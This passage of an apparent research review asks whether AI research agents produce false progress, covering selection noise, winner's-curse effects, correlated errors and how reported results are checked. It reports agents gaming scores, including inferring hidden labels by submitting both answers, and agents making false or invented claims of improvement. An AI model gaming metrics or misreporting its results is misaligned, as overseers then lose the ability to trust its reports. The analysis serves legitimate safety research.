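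The best objection is that some targets are easier to measure than others. Chen and colleagues argue that the danger Bowkis and colleagues describe applies where fallible human judgment decides whether research succeeded, whereas their own experiments used tests chosen in advance. Their agents' gains also held up on tests that the agents had not optimized for. In mathematics, a computer-checked proof leaves little unmeasured once people agree that the formal statement matches what they meant.

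This objection narrows the premise but does not refute it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are still proxies for misbehavior in real use, and that agents have nothing to optimize against when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Scores leave out much more on some tasks than on others, so the argument is much stronger for explaining what a latent means than for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks.

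### The best of many candidates

Akhbari calls the cost of choosing by an imperfect score the "overfitting tax": the more candidates a system ranks, the more likely its top choice is one that the score overrates. Random noise alone is enough to cause this. Suppose that *N* variants are equally good, and that each score includes independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation *s*. The best score is then higher than the average by about

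expected gain from luck = κ × *s*

where κ depends only on *N*. The table applies this to two levels of noise that Chanin measured by rescoring one SAE with new random seeds: 0.009 for sparse probing with one latent and 0.021 for TPP with 50 latents. It is an illustration, not the result of an experiment.

| Variants tried | κ | Gain from luck, sparse probing | Gain from luck, TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
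| 4 | 1.03 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.023 | 0.053 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.035 | 0.081 |

The average TPP score was 0.094, so picking the best of 100 identical SAEs would seem to improve it by more than half. With 10,000 variants, the gain from luck roughly equals the smallest difference that counts as reliable in a comparison of two SAEs. A threshold designed for one comparison therefore gives little protection against false gains after a large search.

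Retesting with fresh seeds removes this gain. The winner is no better than the others, so its expected advantage in a new test is zero. Averaging five new sparse probing scores reduces the noise to 0.004. A researcher comparing designs also needs to retrain each SAE from new seeds, because the table includes only measurement noise.

But retesting can't fix an invalid metric. With 500 latents, SCR had a rank correlation of −0.64 with the true quality of SAEs on artificial data. If score and quality were both normally distributed with that correlation, the highest-scoring of 100 SAEs would be about 1.6 standard deviations worse than average. It would keep scoring well however often anyone retested it.

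### Luck in systems that improve themselves

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect of luck in a real search. A language model repeatedly wrote four new versions of its own instructions for a task, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. After the first round, only 4 to 39 percent of the new versions were real improvements. When the set had 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 questions that the search had not used. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

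Research agents show a similar gap. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on machine learning competitions in which choosing an agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. It attributes the gap to gaming and to repeated use of the validation data. The comparison probably overstates the problem, because choosing by test score also favors entries that scored well on the test by luck.

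The strongest objection to this premise is that more search also finds more real improvements. When variants differ in true quality, the winner's lead over the average is partly real and partly luck. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, luck's expected share of the lead depends only on their variances, as in regressional Goodhart. Trying more variants raises κ, which multiplies both parts equally, so luck's share is the same for ten variants as for ten thousand. The luck part also grows slowly, since going from 100 variants to 10,000 raises κ by only about half. Ordinary noise therefore makes every search look better than it was, but it doesn't make false progress grow faster than real progress.

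That requires something else, such as real improvements running out while the noise stays the same, or a flaw in the metric that few candidates exploit but that raises the score enormously. Wen and colleagues saw flaws of this kind when some agents worked out the hidden labels by submitting both possible answers to a test question and watching which one raised the score. A larger search is more likely to find such a trick at least once, which is enough to inflate the score.

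An agent that consults the same validation set many times could in principle tune its model to the quirks of that set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines what keeps this overfitting small in ordinary machine learning research. The title suggests that the answer involves compression, since a method with a short description has little room to encode the quirks of a particular dataset.

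### Errors without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so where human judgment is systematically flawed, training rewards work with errors that people tend to miss. Reviewers then remove the errors they notice, and those that remain are mostly ones they can't detect.

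They give several reasons why these errors might be harder to catch than people's. Agents may make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it, and they can produce more work than reviewers have time to read. Future agents may also rely on arguments that people cannot follow. If an agent invents a flawed metric, every later project that optimizes it will have the same flaw.

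Errors are also likely to be correlated, because agents share weights and training data. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may fail together. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of *n* studies have equal variances and every pair has correlation ρ, the studies are worth

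*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With an illustrative ρ of 0.3, ten studies are worth 2.7 and a thousand are worth 3.3. Automation could therefore multiply the number of papers by a hundred and add very little evidence, while someone who treated the papers as independent would become far too confident.

Some evidence suggests that agents converge on the same ideas. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 98 percent of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95 percent of those for reducing power seeking used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another. Wen and colleagues' agents also drifted toward a few approaches, but much less when each started from a different research direction. But similar methods don't necessarily lead to the same mistakes, and neither study measured how correlated the agents'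 errors were.

### Whether anyone notices

Agents make many false claims. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined 119 records of agents working on tasks such as chip design and training language models. They checked the agents' claimed improvements against the logged results and found that only 16 to 29 percent were real. Akhbari cites an audit of coding agents that found made-up or invalid results in 8 of 10 tasks.

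But these errors are poor evidence that errors go unnoticed, because the researchers found them. Shi and colleagues used a language model to extract and classify quotations from the records, and a program to verify the quotations and do most of the scoring. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers read the agents' drafts over dozens of rounds, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments, so the problem was that they didn't fix known errors.

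Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Their claim is about harder tasks in the future, and errors that no reviewer notices are hard to count. There is better evidence that people will run short of time to review. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that they would need months to review what their agents produced in weeks.

### Cheap checks and human mistakes

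One reply to the whole argument is that agents also make checking cheaper. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, while running one of their agents cost about $4 an hour in model use. At that price, a team could afford to test every new interpretability method on a random network and repeat every result with new seeds, checks that people have often skipped. Agents' logs also include the failed experiments that researchers seldom publish, so a reader can see how many attempts preceded a success.

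Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average exaggeration in the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Stricter rules for accepting changes did not produce better final instructions. Small checks can therefore make reported progress more accurate on average without speeding up real progress. Checks also have to test the right thing. A hundred replications with the same invalid metric would all agree, and an agent that checks another agent built on the same model may miss the same errors.

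Another reply is that people first made these mistakes without AI research agents. They trained probes that memorized words, praised SAEs for reconstruction, and treated wrong answers as evidence of forgetting. They also corrected some of these mistakes fairly quickly. Control tasks appeared within three years of the first influential probing papers, and researchers showed that knowledge could return after unlearning the same year WMDP came out. If automation speeds up both mistakes and corrections, the share of false results might not change.

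Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has the same weakness and that repeated testing usually corrects it. But they argue that alignment may not allow time for this, since a developer who trusts a mistaken safety assessment could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. That is a good reason for caution about safety decisions, but it applies less to a paper claiming that one SAE is better than another, where a mistake mainly wastes effort.

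The argument is therefore strongest where people judge agents' results by the same weak metric the agents optimized. The evidence so far is fairly encouraging where people keep separate tests hidden from the agents. It is still unproven that apparent progress will generally grow faster than real progress, because that depends on how quickly checking improves as well as how quickly agents produce results.

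### Evidence that would count for or against the argument

The argument is that false progress would grow with automation, so the most useful evidence would compare small searches with large ones. If a smaller share of the measured gain carried over to hidden tests as agents tried more candidates, that would support the argument. A steady or rising share would count against it. Chen and colleagues found that their models behaved better in simulated conversations as the models' benchmark scores rose. This counts against the argument in the case of misbehavior that people already know how to measure. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended evaluations with newer models. If agents become as good at open-ended research as at raising scores, people will have less reason to rely on scores.

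Researchers could test for shared errors by having both people and agents built on a different model replicate a large set of findings. The argument would gain support if the findings that failed to replicate tended to come from the same model or rely on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another use agents to look for them. If the second team caught errors in agents' papers as reliably as in people's, that would be evidence against the claim that agents' errors are harder to notice.

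Researchers could measure false progress most directly with a null baseline, a task on which no improvement is possible, such as choosing among SAEs that differ only in their random seed. They would give agents this task and count the improvements reported, all of which would be false. Repeating the test with more agents and more computing power would show how quickly false progress grows and whether the agents' own checks keep up with it.
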